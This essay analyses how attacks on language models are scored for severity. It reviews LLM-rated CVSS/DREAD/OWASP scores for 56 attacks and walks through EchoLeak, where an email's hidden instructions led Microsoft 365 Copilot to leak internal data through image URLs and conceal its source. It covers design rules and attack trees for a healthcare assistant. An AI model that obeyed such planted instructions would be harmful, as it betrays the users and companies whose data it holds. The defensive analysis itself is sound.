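Each method has its own numerical scale, so only the ratings are meant to be compared across rows, and they disagree. Under OWASP's original rule, the business impact of 6.25 would be the only impact score used, and the attack would be Critical. But no actual business was involved, so nobody could have had good information about the business impact.

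### Three language models as raters

The 56 attacks belong to seven families of eight. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and the model behind the search service Perplexity AI rated them independently. Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged the three ratings for each factor and rounded the result. They also read the models' reasoning and questioned it when they saw a misunderstanding. For example, GPT-4o first treated discoverability as how well researchers knew about an attack, and lowered one score from 8 to 5 after Mansour Bahar and Wazan explained the term.

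The researchers used language models to rate the attacks because they thought that doing it by hand could take months or even years. That seems too pessimistic. Rating 56 attacks with four methods requires 224 assessments, and at half an hour each, one analyst would finish in about three weeks.

To check the procedure, Mansour Bahar and Wazan had the models score nine conventional vulnerabilities from 2014 to 2019 that already had official ratings. Seven of the nine CVSS ratings matched the official ones on every metric. One of the other two was badly wrong. The models rated the attack as requiring no privileges, while the official rating was high, and this difference raises the score from 7.2 to 9.8. Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute the differences mainly to changes in technology since the original ratings. Such changes could explain why attackers no longer exploit a flaw, but not why exploiting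 it would require fewer privileges. On SSVC, only one of the nine ratings matched completely.

Even the seven matches are weak evidence, because the official ratings had been public for years and may have been in the models' training data. The check also included no attacks on language models and did not use DREAD or the OWASP method.

### How much the scores vary

Averaging the published scores within each family gives the following results.

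| Family | What the attacker does | DREAD | CVSS | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box jailbreaks | Gets round a model's restrictions with access to its parameters | 6.8 | 7.7 | 2.8 |
| Black-box jailbreaks | Does the same by sending prompts only | 7.2 | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| Prompt injection | Gets the model to follow planted instructions | 7.1 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| Evasion | Alters a text so that a model misclassifies it | 7.0 | 6.9 | 2.8 |
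| Model extraction | Recovers training data, personal details or hidden prompts | 7.0 | 7.5 | 3.6 |
| Model inference | Finds out whether certain data were in the training set | 6.8 | 8.2 | 3.7 |
| Poisoning and backdoors | Corrupts the model or its data | 7.2 | 7.2 | 4.2 |

The attack families' DREAD averages differ by less than half a point. CVSS and OWASP separate the families better, but model inference ranks as most severe under CVSS and poisoning does under OWASP. Under DREAD, model inference ranks last or nearly last.

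Mansour Bahar and Wazan mostly examined the factors instead of the final scores. They calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for each DREAD and OWASP factor within each attack family. The damage scores of the eight prompt injections are four 7s and four 8s, so the coefficient is 6.7%. The coefficient for damage is below 10% in five of the seven families, and every damage score in the study is between 6 and 9. Discoverability scores are between 4 and 7. Reproducibility varies most. Its highest reported coefficient is 21%, for prompt injection, but the listed scores give about 15%. Most of the OWASP factors for attackers and flaws have coefficients below 10%, and all eight extraction attacks have the same opportunity score and the same financial damage score.

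The coefficient can also make trivial differences look large when the mean is low. The highest in the OWASP results is 83%, for loss of availability through evasion attacks, where all eight scores are 0 or 1. Recalculating the coefficient from those scores gives 58%.

CVSS metrics are categories, so Mansour Bahar and Wazan measured their variation with entropy, which is 0 if all eight attacks in a family have the same value and 1 if they divide evenly between two. The attack vector is Network for 55 of the 56 attacks, and none of the 56 affects availability. Scope, confidentiality and integrity vary mostly between families. For example, confidentiality loss is High for all the extraction and inference attacks and for no others. Attack complexity, which is High for 27 attacks and Low for 29, is the only metric that varies within every family. No other metric varies within the evasion, extraction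 and inference families, so each of these families has only two scores. Extraction and inference have the same two, 6.8 and 8.6, although recovering someone's phone number from a model is usually worse than learning that a document was in its training data.

The final scores vary more than this suggests. Across all 56 attacks, the coefficient of variation is about 9% for DREAD, 14% for CVSS and 19% for OWASP. Published CVSS scores range from 5.3 to 9.3, with 22 attacks rated Medium, 32 High and two Critical. The true range is probably wider, because three black-box jailbreak scores are too high for the values listed beside them, and one printed as 5.4 should be 3.7. "Minimal variation" fairly describes the DREAD scores but exaggerates how similar the CVSS scores are. SSVC is the least useful for ranking because it gives 47 of the 56 attacks its most urgent outcome.

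Variation alone also doesn't establish whether a method is good, since random scores would vary a great deal. Judging the methods would require independent evidence of which attacks are worse, and the study has none.

### Disagreement hidden by the averages

Averaging the ratings hid disagreements about the white-box jailbreaks. One of these attacks, GCG, adds a calculated string of characters to a prompt. Its CVSS score was 8.7 from GPT-4o's ratings, 7.4 from Llama's and 5.9 from Perplexity's, and the combined score was 7.5. GPT-4o rated the loss of confidentiality High and the other two rated it None, so the average was Low, which none of them had chosen. Across the eight white-box attacks, the choice of rater affected the score at least as much as the choice of attack. The highest and lowest raters differed by two points on average, while the combined scores ranged only from 6.9 to 8.5.

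Llama gave seven of the eight white-box attacks identical CVSS ratings. When GPT-4o gave two attacks the same OWASP scores, Mansour Bahar and Wazan asked it for distinct evaluations, and it changed three values by one point each. The request is awkward in a study of how much scores vary, but it can only have increased the variation, so it doesn't explain why they found so little.

The combined ratings also contradict each other between methods, which is more worrying. The raters gave the automated jailbreak PAIR a low loss of confidentiality and a high loss of integrity under CVSS, but 8 for confidentiality and 1 for integrity under the OWASP method. The definitions differ slightly, but not enough to justify the reversal. Some of the differences between attacks are probably noise of this kind, and averaging may have hidden some real differences.

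Better models might rate more consistently, but newer ones have not solved the problem. Help Net Security's *LLMs can assist with vulnerability scoring, but context still matters* (2025) reports that six models, including GPT-5, gave promising results in some areas and were consistently weak in others. *AutoCVSS*, by Sanvito, Arriciati and colleagues, also tests language models as CVSS raters and is more favourable to using them as a complement in scoring. Both studies concern ordinary software vulnerabilities, so neither repeats the experiment with the 56 attacks.

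### Attacks without a system around them

Even excellent human raters would have struggled to score these attacks, because an attack in a research paper isn't tied to a particular deployment. HotFlip, an evasion attack that changes letters in a text to mislead a classifier, has a damage score of 7. It would do almost no damage to a classifier that sorts film reviews, but someone could get hurt if the classifier screens messages for threats of violence. A rater who doesn't know how the classifier is used will reasonably choose a score in the upper middle of the scale, and will do the same for other attacks.

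Suppose an attacker uses indirect prompt injection against two products, and the exploitability part of the CVSS score stays at 1.62. One product is a chatbot that answers questions from public web pages and has no tools. The attacker can distort an answer but can't steal anything, so the loss of confidentiality is None and the loss of integrity is Low. The impact part is 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41, and the score is 3.1. The other product is the company assistant, which can email confidential passages to anyone and write in the company's name. If both losses are High, the impact part is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.18, and the score is 6.8. The same attack's score differs by 3.7 points between the two products, nearly as much as the 4.0-point range of the published scores for all 56 attacks.

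The company would also get its priorities wrong if it followed the general list. Two of the 56 attacks resemble the poisoned invoice. These are indirect prompt injection and retrieval poisoning, which misleads a model through malicious documents. Both have a published CVSS score of 5.9, and 47 other attacks score higher. On DREAD, retrieval poisoning scores 5.8, below 52 others. Six of the eight model-inference attacks score 8.6 on CVSS, near the top of the list, but they can't reveal whether a given company document exists if the provider doesn't train on the company's documents.

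Long before anyone applied its methods to language models, OWASP warned in its *Top 10 2017 Note About Risks* (2017) that its ratings for classes of web flaw ignore the likely attacker, the technical details of the application and the effect on the business. OWASP's *Top 10-2017 Details About Risk Factors* (2017) adds that even a severe weakness may pose little risk if no attacker is in a position to use it. The ratings of the 56 attacks leave out the same information, so the omission is not specific to language models.

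Mansour Bahar and Wazan partly acknowledge the problem. They list the "absence of target-specific context" among the causes of their result, and they treat it as a reason to design new metrics that consider the model's architecture and whether its training data were sensitive. But an analyst who scores a flaw in a particular product with CVSS already has much of that context and can add more with the environmental metrics.

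The choice of attacks also explains some of the uniformity. Nearly all of them work over a network because the researchers who devised them were studying models that people use over a network. "Network" is therefore the correct value for the 55 attacks that received it, and the repetition isn't a fault in the metric. Availability never varies because the sample contains no attacks designed to exhaust a system's resources, although Mansour Bahar and Wazan describe such attacks in their survey. The study also had no control group of conventional attack classes. The official ratings of the nine older vulnerabilities include three attack vectors, and seven of the nine affect availability, but nine are too few for a comparison, and they were chosen for another purpose.

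Some of the criticism holds even when attacks are scored in the context of a particular system. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) scores whole attack paths through a healthcare system and finds differences between attacks, but it still found CVSS 3.1 a poor fit in places. CVSS 3.1 cannot directly represent an attack that runs up the cost of using a model, or one that traps an agent in a loop of tool calls. Analysts have to approximate these with the ordinary exploitability metrics, so different families of attack get similar values. The paper considers CVSS 4.0 better suited to such systems. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes another scoring system, also criticizes CVSS for having no adjustments for risks specific to AI.

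The severity methods also poorly handle attacks that succeed only some of the time. Mansour Bahar and Wazan propose including success rates and adding more levels of attack complexity. They also want metrics for harms such as misinformation and biased output, which fit badly under confidentiality, integrity and availability. For example, a chatbot can give dangerous medical advice while leaking nothing and running normally.

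The impact scores are therefore probably so uniform within each family mainly because the attacks were scored without a specific system. The coarse treatment of difficulty is at least partly a fault of the metrics. The study can't measure how much each factor contributes. A better test would have people score the same 56 attacks in several real products, and a similar number of conventional attack classes without any product.

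## EchoLeak: one Copilot flaw rated by severity and traced through the system

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An outsider could email someone at a company that used Copilot and make the assistant send internal data to the outsider's server, without the recipient clicking on anything. Researchers at Aim Security had a working attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the fix to May and the public disclosure to 11 June, when the flaw entered the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft reported no attacks on customers.

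The EchoLeak attack closely resembles the supplier's poisoned invoice. It affected a specific product, whereas language models scored the 56 attacks in the abstract. Both EchoLeak's scores and its path through the product are public.

### Two scores for one flaw

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 under CVSS 3.1, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists both scores.

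| Metric | In EchoLeak | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | The attacker sends an email from anywhere | Network | Network |
| Attack Complexity | The attacker gets past several filters | Low | Low |
| Privileges Required | The attacker needs no account at the company | None | None |
| User Interaction | Nobody clicks, but an employee has to use Copilot | None | None |
| Scope | Harm may or may not count as spreading beyond Copilot | Changed | Unchanged |
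| Confidentiality | Internal data leaves the company | High | High |
| Integrity | The attacker influences Copilot's answer | Low | None |
| Availability | Copilot keeps working | None | None |
| Base score | | 9.3, Critical | 7.5, High |

The two scores differ only because of Scope and integrity. Changing Scope alone in NVD's version raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and also changing the loss of integrity from none to low raises it to 9.3. The entry includes no reasons for either choice. Microsoft may have treated Copilot and the mailboxes it reads as separate systems, while NVD treated them as one. Microsoft's low integrity rating is harder to explain, because its description of the flaw mentions only disclosure. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' own account, calls the result a "complete compromise"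 of Copilot's data integrity.

Some values that Microsoft and NVD agree on are also debatable. The attack begins only when an employee asks Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email. If an analyst counted that as user interaction, Microsoft's score would fall to 8.2 and NVD's to 6.5. CVSS 4.0 has an intermediate value for attacks in which the victim only uses the product normally, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the 4.0 score as pending.

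The disagreement matters to companies that set deadlines by severity band. INCIBE's page shows only the 9.3 and Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows only the 7.5, so two companies with the same policy could set different deadlines if they use different feeds. Microsoft's full vector also records that exploit code was unproven and that an official fix existed. Including those two facts lowers the score from 9.3 to 8.1, which is in the High band, as is 7.5.

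### Microsoft's severity scale for AI

Microsoft also rates such flaws on its own scale of Critical, Important, Moderate and Low. In *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023), it announced a classification that would let outside researchers and its own engineers discuss reports in the same terms. The Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws, uses it to triage them and set their severity, and also considers how easy they are to exploit. In the version online in November 2024, Microsoft rated the main types of flaw as follows.

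| What the attacker can do | Condition | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Steal another user's data, or act for that user, by prompt injection | No user interaction | Critical |
| The same | One or more clicks | Important |
| Only influence the output by prompt injection | Any | Content issue, which Microsoft assesses separately |
| Poison a model | The model affects other users | Critical |
| The same | The model affects only the attacker | Low |
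| Copy a model | Confidential, general or public model | Critical, Important or Low |
| Learn whether a record was in the training data | Confidential data, or anything less sensitive | Moderate or Low |
| Extract the system prompt | Any | Not in scope |

EchoLeak belongs in the first row. Microsoft's classification is a severity list, but it depends on more context than a general score for "prompt injection" would. The same technique can be rated Critical, Important or not a security issue, depending on what it achieves in the product. The ratings also differ from the CVSS scores for the 56 attacks. Most attacks that reveal whether data were in a training set ranked near the top on CVSS, but Microsoft rates such flaws Moderate at most.

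Microsoft's severity ratings can also account for some combinations of flaws. Its scale for Windows puts a flaw in a higher class if an attacker can combine it with intended behaviour to do more damage, but someone has to discover the combination first.

Microsoft took five months to fix EchoLeak despite its Critical rating. Adir Gruss, a cofounder of Aim, called that a very long time for such a flaw (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Gruss attributed part of the delay to the flaw's novelty, because it took time to find the right teams and explain the problem to them.

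The scales also diverged on SearchLeak, a later Copilot flaw that let an attacker steal emails and files after a victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft marked it critical but scored it only 6.5 on CVSS, while NVD gave it 7.5, this time the higher score. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) attributes Microsoft's 6.5 to the required click. Under the 2024 classification, the click should also have made the flaw Important rather than critical. Microsoft may have changed the table since, or judged SearchLeak easy enough to exploit to deserve the higher rating.

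### From the email to the attacker's server

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the data that person can access, including email, files and chats. It adds what it finds to the model's context, the text the model uses to produce its answer. The numbered double bars in this diagram mark the trust boundaries that the stolen data or the attacker's instructions crossed.

```
outside sender --||1--> mailbox --+
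                                  |
internal files and chats ---------+--> retrieval --||2--> model's context

|

model

|

==== 3

|

v
attacker's server <--||5-- Teams service <--||4-- browser <-- answer
```

The attacker's email contained instructions for Copilot to put the most sensitive item in its context into the address of an image. When the browser tried to load the image, it sent the address, including the data, outside the company. Microsoft had controls at several points along this path.

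| Boundary | Control | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outside sender to mailbox | Ordinary email filters | The email was plain text with no malware |
| 2. Retrieved text to model's context | A classifier that detects prompt injection | The email seemed to address a human reader and never mentioned an AI |
| 3. Model to displayed answer | A filter that removes external links and images | It missed a less common way of writing them |
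| 4. Browser to the network | A list of domains from which the page may load images | The list included a Microsoft Teams service |
| 5. Teams service to outside server | None that stopped the request | The service fetched addresses on request, including the attacker's |

The first row partly reflects Reddy and Gujral's assumption that the victim's company had normal email security. They used only public data and didn't reproduce the attack. The other rows follow the discoverers' account.

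Aim's researchers also had to get Copilot to retrieve the email. They wrote a long message covering many ordinary office topics, so that many questions would match some part of it. Copilot normally names its sources, but they instructed it in the email not to mention this one, so the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

No control separated the outsider's words from the company's files once both were in the context. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to a program with few rights getting a more privileged program to open files for it. Everything in the context could leak, including the chat history and the files retrieved for the question, but the attack couldn't reach files the employee had no right to open.

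The diagram also shows what each possible repair would have achieved. If the filter at boundary 3 had recognised the other way of writing links and images, this version of the attack would have failed. A stricter list at boundary 4 alone would have stopped the browser from loading the image, but the attacker could still have had Copilot display a link and waited for a click. On Microsoft's scale, that repair would have lowered the flaw from Critical to Important.

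Improving the classifier would have been a less certain fix. If a classifier catches 95% of malicious emails and its errors are independent, an attacker who sends 20 different ones has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The errors probably aren't quite independent, but an attacker can also learn from failed attempts.

Reddy and Gujral list eight defences and the attack steps each should work against. In their table, strictly limiting what the browser can load stops the automatic theft, but separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt doesn't stop it on its own. They describe the table's check marks as coverage "in our tests", but elsewhere they write that they ran no experiments, so the table shows their reasoning, not test results. They also write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses outsiders' emails to answer internal questions, yet the table marks that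 defence as failing against the automatic theft. The text is more convincing, because an email that never enters the context can't instruct the model.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An engineer can also judge a design by its combination of capabilities, without tracing every connection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. He argues that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent with all three. Loading an image or showing the user a link counts as external communication.

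Copilot had all three. It could read internal files, outsiders could email text to it, and its answers could make a browser contact another server. Willison (2025) applied the trifecta to EchoLeak on the day of the disclosure. He saw no need for the term "LLM scope violation", because a dozen products had already had similar flaws. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, which a researcher reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. In that attack, a phishing email made Copilot search the victim's inbox and put what it found into a link. EchoLeak was an advance for attackers because the victim no longer had to click a link, but the route from an email through the inbox to a link was already known.

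Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until someone finds a reliable defence against prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes state or communicates externally.

Under the Rule of Two, an agent that needs all three properties should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The third property is broader than Willison's because "changes state" includes actions such as deleting files or making payments, so the rule covers sabotage and fraud as well as theft.

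The rule leaves Microsoft three options for Copilot. It could keep outsiders' emails out of the context, but then an employee couldn't ask what a supplier had promised. It could deny Copilot access to internal data, which would defeat the purpose of the product. Or it could block every route from an answer to an outside server, which would remove some links and images. The last option takes the least away from users, and Willison reports that vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the outbound route.

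The result depends on how well the engineer knows the system. Copilot couldn't send email by itself, and Microsoft had a link filter and a list of permitted domains. An engineer who trusted those controls could reasonably have concluded that Copilot lacked property C and satisfied the rule. Copilot had that property only because the filter was incomplete and a permitted service forwarded requests. Aim's researchers spent about three months reverse engineering the system to find this out.

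Both rules also cannot rank systems that have all three capabilities. One assistant might read job applications and see the interview calendar, while another reads suppliers' emails and sees the plans for a merger. If both can contact outside servers, both break the rules, but a company that can repair only one this month should start with the second. It needs estimates of exposure and impact to see that.

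The rules don't show where to put a control either. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares EchoLeak with ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. Both attacks began with an email and ended with private data on an attacker's server. In ShadowLeak, the request that sent the data out came from the provider's servers, so it might not have appeared in the logs of the user's browser or the company's machines. Restricting what the browser can load would have blocked EchoLeak's last steps but would not have stopped ShadowLeak.

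Some serious harms also remain possible when an agent satisfies the Rule of Two. The diagram described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels any two of the properties "Safe". But even if the company assistant could only answer employees, it could still pass on a supplier's false bank account number. Meta is more careful in its text. It describes the rule as a supplement to other security principles, excludes misinformation from its scope, and warns that users may approve actions without reading them.

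### Microsoft's 2026 guidance on threat modelling

In its 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, Microsoft tells developers to start with what they want to protect, including data, users' trust and the integrity of instructions. They should then study how the system actually operates, including how it assembles prompts, which outside sources it reads, which tools it can use and where a person has to approve an action. Microsoft calls prompt assembly a "first-class security boundary" and advises treating every point where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default.

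The guidance fits EchoLeak well, though it doesn't mention the flaw. An engineer who followed it would examine boundary 2 and the mixture of text behind it, and ask which outside services the answer could reach. The recommended defences include separating instructions from untrusted content, limiting the system's access, restricting external calls to a permitted list and checking outputs before data leaves. Copilot already had versions of the last two when Aim attacked it. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft had tried to block such attacks at several points, so its engineers had evidently anticipated something like this path, but they still needed someone to test whether each control worked.

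Microsoft recommends prioritizing risks by impact alone, rather than the usual likelihood multiplied by impact, because something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. It suggests using likelihood to choose the response. Frequent failures need automated controls, while people can handle rare but severe ones.

Ranking the small company assistant's risks by impact alone would move an intruder at the model's provider who reads the prompts from sixth place to a tie for first with the poisoned invoice and the takeover of the web server. That seems less sensible for one company than for Microsoft. If staff ask the assistant 2,000 questions a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about once every 500 days. The argument from scale also applies better to accidents than to attacks, since an attacker chooses when to try and can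 try repeatedly. Microsoft partly restores exposure to the ranking by treating outside data as high-risk, but a large product may have many entry points for such data with the same impact, and the guidance has no rule for ordering them.

### Before disclosure, on the day and after the patch

Before June 2025, a customer who relied on published scores would have found no entry for EchoLeak. They could have seen in Microsoft's classification that zero-click data theft by prompt injection was rated Critical, but not that Copilot was vulnerable to it. A customer who diagrammed Copilot's data flows could have identified the threat, especially after the 2024 flaw. But the diagram wouldn't have shown the gap in Microsoft's filter, and Ravia believes that no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. The customer could still have limited what an attacker could steal by choosing which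 employees got Copilot and removing excessive access to files.

Microsoft had more options because it could inspect and change every boundary inside the product. A threat model could have led its engineers to test the link filter or shorten the list of permitted domains, while it mostly helped customers decide how much to trust the product.

On the day of disclosure, EchoLeak's score of 9.3 marked it as serious, but customers had nothing to install. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reported that Microsoft had already closed the hole and published the notice only for transparency. The most useful item in the catalogue entry was therefore the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", which means that the software runs only on the vendor's servers. A team that ranked flaws by score could have put EchoLeak at the top of its list and then found no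 work to do. With diagrams of its other assistants, it could have used the day to look for the same path in them. Gruss warned that products from other companies might have similar flaws.

EchoLeak's published numbers remained high after the patch. EPSS, a statistical model, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. In November 2026, about a year and a half after the fix, GCVE still listed EchoLeak's estimate as 7.2%, higher than for 94% of catalogued flaws. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists another Copilot flaw with the same CVSS vector, but its estimate was 0.5%, at the 40th percentile. Neither number helps customers much, because they can't patch the service themselves and the vendor has already patched it.

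The fix also left the basic design in place, since an assistant for office work still has to read outsiders' emails alongside internal files. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft introduced options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications, which would give customers a control they had lacked. Microsoft (2025) describes further defenses, including marking untrusted text and "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods". Such blocking is more dependable than a classifier, but it covers only methods Microsoft knows about. Microsoft advises developers to expect some injections to succeed.

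SearchLeak came a year after EchoLeak and led to the same kind of data theft from Copilot, but it began with a link instead of an email. An engineer who had kept the EchoLeak diagram would already have had the internal data and the need to control outgoing requests marked on it, but would have had to add the link as an entry point.

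## A hospital assistant: scoring whole attack paths

EchoLeak had no severity score until someone found it, and a team still designing a product has no known flaws to score. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (March 2026), Neha Nagaraja and Hayretdin Bahsi of Northern Arizona University try to work around this by combining the two procedures. They diagram an AI assistant for healthcare, trace the paths by which an attacker could do serious harm, and score each path with numbers taken from known flaws in other products.

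### Five components and eight boundaries

The assistant is hypothetical, and its design follows openCHA, an open-source framework for health chatbots. Patients and clinicians type questions into a web application. An orchestrator plans the steps, fetches records from the healthcare platform, calls outside services such as a translator and a medical knowledge base, and sends the collected text to a language model. Nagaraja and Bahsi drew the data-flow diagram in an earlier study, *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*. The diagram shows five outside parties, seven processes, four data stores, 33 data flows and eight trust boundaries.

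| Boundary | Inside it | What crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Patient or clinician | Questions for the web application |
| Healthcare platform | The platform and the patient database | Requests for records |
| External resources | Translator, knowledge base, analysis models | Text and results exchanged with the orchestrator |
| Orchestrator | Task planner, task executor, working data | Exchanges with the web application, platform, outside services and model |
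| LLM interaction | The language model | Prompts and answers |
| External communication | An outside repository of models | New model versions |
| Model management | Deployment process and model store | Files from the repository, data from the model |
| Logging and metrics | Monitoring process and logs | Performance data from the model |

They then applied STRIDE to each element. Not every threat type applies to every kind of element, but a diagram of this size still has up to 167 combinations to consider.

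Prompt injection appeared twice, as tampering with the data flow from the user to the web application and as tampering with the model. Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that security engineers can therefore filter the input while machine-learning engineers train the model to reject bad prompts. But listing threats by element puts a hijacked account under the user and a harmful instruction under the model, without recording that the first makes the second possible.

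Nagaraja and Bahsi also assume that components inside the same boundary trust one another and that data flows between them are safe. This assumption doesn't suit the orchestrator, because if text from an outside translator gets into its working data, the task planner will trust it. Memory poisoning, one of the attacks they describe later, exploits this trust.

### Attack trees for three goals

An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and branches down through the steps that could achieve it. Nagaraja and Bahsi built one tree for each of three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and disrupting access to them. Three kinds of node connect the steps:

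- At an OR node, any one of the steps below it is enough.
- At an AND node, the attacker needs all of them, in any order.
- At a sequential-AND node, the attacker needs all of them in a fixed order.

An attack-defence tree also attaches countermeasures to the steps they obstruct. The prompt-injection branch for interfering with medical procedures looks like this, with each step's exploitability on the right.

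```
Interfere with a medical procedure by prompt injection
(sequential AND)
|
+-- 1. Gain control of what reaches the model (OR)
|      +-- hijack a user's account           2.84
|      +-- hijack a user's machine           3.89
|      +-- be a malicious user               2.84
|      +-- steal an API key                  2.07
|      +-- intercept the web session         2.22
|
+-- 2. Deliver harmful instructions (OR)
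       +-- directly, in a prompt             3.89
       +-- indirectly, through a translator,
           knowledge base or tool            3.89
```

The same tree has four other branches. An attacker could take over a session that the system failed to isolate or clear, manipulate the orchestrator so that it adds tasks or performs them in the wrong order, tamper with the model, or intercept the connection between the user and the web application. The tree for leaking records has three branches, and the tree for disrupting access has seven, including floods of prompts and agents trapped in endless loops.

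Nearly every branch has the same two stages, a precondition that gives the attacker a foothold and an execution step that uses it. This makes it possible to compare controls that keep attackers out with controls that limit what they can do once inside.

### From single steps to a path score

To score a step at the bottom of a tree, Nagaraja and Bahsi find a published flaw in some other product that involves the same technique and copy its CVSS 3.1 values. If several flaws fit, they use the one that is easiest to exploit. If none fits, they estimate the values from similar flaws. The exploitability of the step is then

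E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI,

where the four factors are the usual CVSS weights for attack vector, attack complexity, privileges required and user interaction. Hijacking a user's account gets 2.84, because it needs low privileges, and the highest possible value is 3.89.

At an OR node, the method takes the highest exploitability among the alternatives, because an attacker will choose the easiest. At both kinds of AND node, it takes the lowest, because the hardest step limits the attacker. It adds impact only once, at the goal, so the same harm isn't counted at several steps and one branch can appear in several trees with the same exploitability. Each goal has a High loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability and no loss of the other two, so the impact part is always 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60.

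Another rule replaces the execution step's own attack complexity with the value, Low or High, that most of the alternative preconditions have. A tie counts as High. Nagaraja and Bahsi reason that an attacker with a stable foothold will find the next step easier than one who depends on rare timing.

The attacker in the example has two ways in. One has an exploitability of 2.8 and Low complexity, and the other has 1.6 and High complexity. The attacker takes the easier one, so the first stage gets 2.8. The execution step has High complexity and an assumed exploitability of 2.1. The path uses the lower of the two stages' values, so its score is 2.1 + 3.60 = 5.7.

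*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* calls the High value in this example a "tie-free majority", but one Low and one High is a tie, and the score depends on how it is broken. Changing the complexity from High to Low multiplies exploitability by 0.77 / 0.44 = 1.75, which would raise the execution step to about 3.7. The way in, at 2.8, would then be the harder stage, and the path would score 6.4.

The real prompt-injection branch has no tie. Four of its five preconditions have Low complexity. The easiest precondition has an exploitability of 3.89, as do both forms of injection. Adding 3.60 and rounding up gives 7.5.

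The choice between OR and AND can matter as much as the numbers. For model tampering, the text describes two preconditions, access to the model's files and a missing integrity check, as enabling the attack "together", which sounds like an AND node. The paper's results for the orchestrator imply that the missing check has an exploitability of 2.84, so a path that needs both preconditions couldn't score above 6.5. The published score is 7.5, which is possible only if either precondition is enough on its own.

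### Thirteen of fifteen branches score 7.5

The three trees have 15 main branches, and their scores hardly differ.

| Goal | Branches that score 7.5 | Other branches |
|---|---|---|
| Interfering with medical procedures | Prompt injection, session mismanagement, orchestration errors, model tampering | Interception of the web session, 5.9 |
| Leaking health records | Compromised user sessions, compromised model sessions, extraction of data from the model | None |
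| Disrupting access | Orchestrator abuse, resource exhaustion, failure of outside services, prompt injection, model tampering, access-control abuse | Prompt flooding, 6.5 |

These results don't support one of Nagaraja and Bahsi's main claims, that scoring whole paths restores meaningful differences between CVSS scores. Mansour Bahar and Wazan had found that the scores vary little when each attack is scored alone, but the scores for whole paths vary even less. The coefficient of variation is only about 6% for the 15 branches, compared with 14% for the 56 isolated attacks. The samples are too different for an exact comparison, but path scoring clearly hasn't spread the scores out. One of the two exceptions, prompt flooding, is also weakly supported, because the flaw it used had no official CVSS 3.1 score and Nagaraja and Bahsi derived the values themselves.

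They attribute the clustering to two deliberate choices. They modelled parts of the system that attackers can reach over a network, and they gave each goal a single High impact, which limits any path's score to 7.5. The combining rules also push branches towards that maximum. A branch scores 7.5 if just one precondition and one execution step have an exploitability of 3.89, so each additional alternative makes that score more likely. A more thorough tree therefore tends to produce a less informative score.

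Nagaraja and Bahsi also answer that equal scores don't mean equivalent risks, because the trees show where the weaknesses are. Prompt injection depends mostly on compromised user machines and weak checks on prompts, while orchestration errors depend on missing integrity checks and poor separation of context. This is useful, but an engineer could learn it from the trees without calculating any CVSS scores.

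Simpler ratings by the same researchers separate the branches better. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) rated the likelihood of the same five routes from 1 to 5, based on the clinical knowledge and technical effort each requires.

| Route to interfering with medical procedures | Likelihood | CVSS path score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 4 | 7.5 |
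| Session mismanagement | 3 to 4 | 7.5 |
| Interception of the web session | 3 | 5.9 |
| Orchestration errors | 2 to 3 | 7.5 |
| Model tampering | 2 to 3 | 7.5 |

The ratings put model tampering near the bottom because it requires access to the model's weights or training pipeline, but it ties for first under the path method. This may be partly because the complexity rule replaces the difficulty of the tampering itself with the difficulty of the preconditions.

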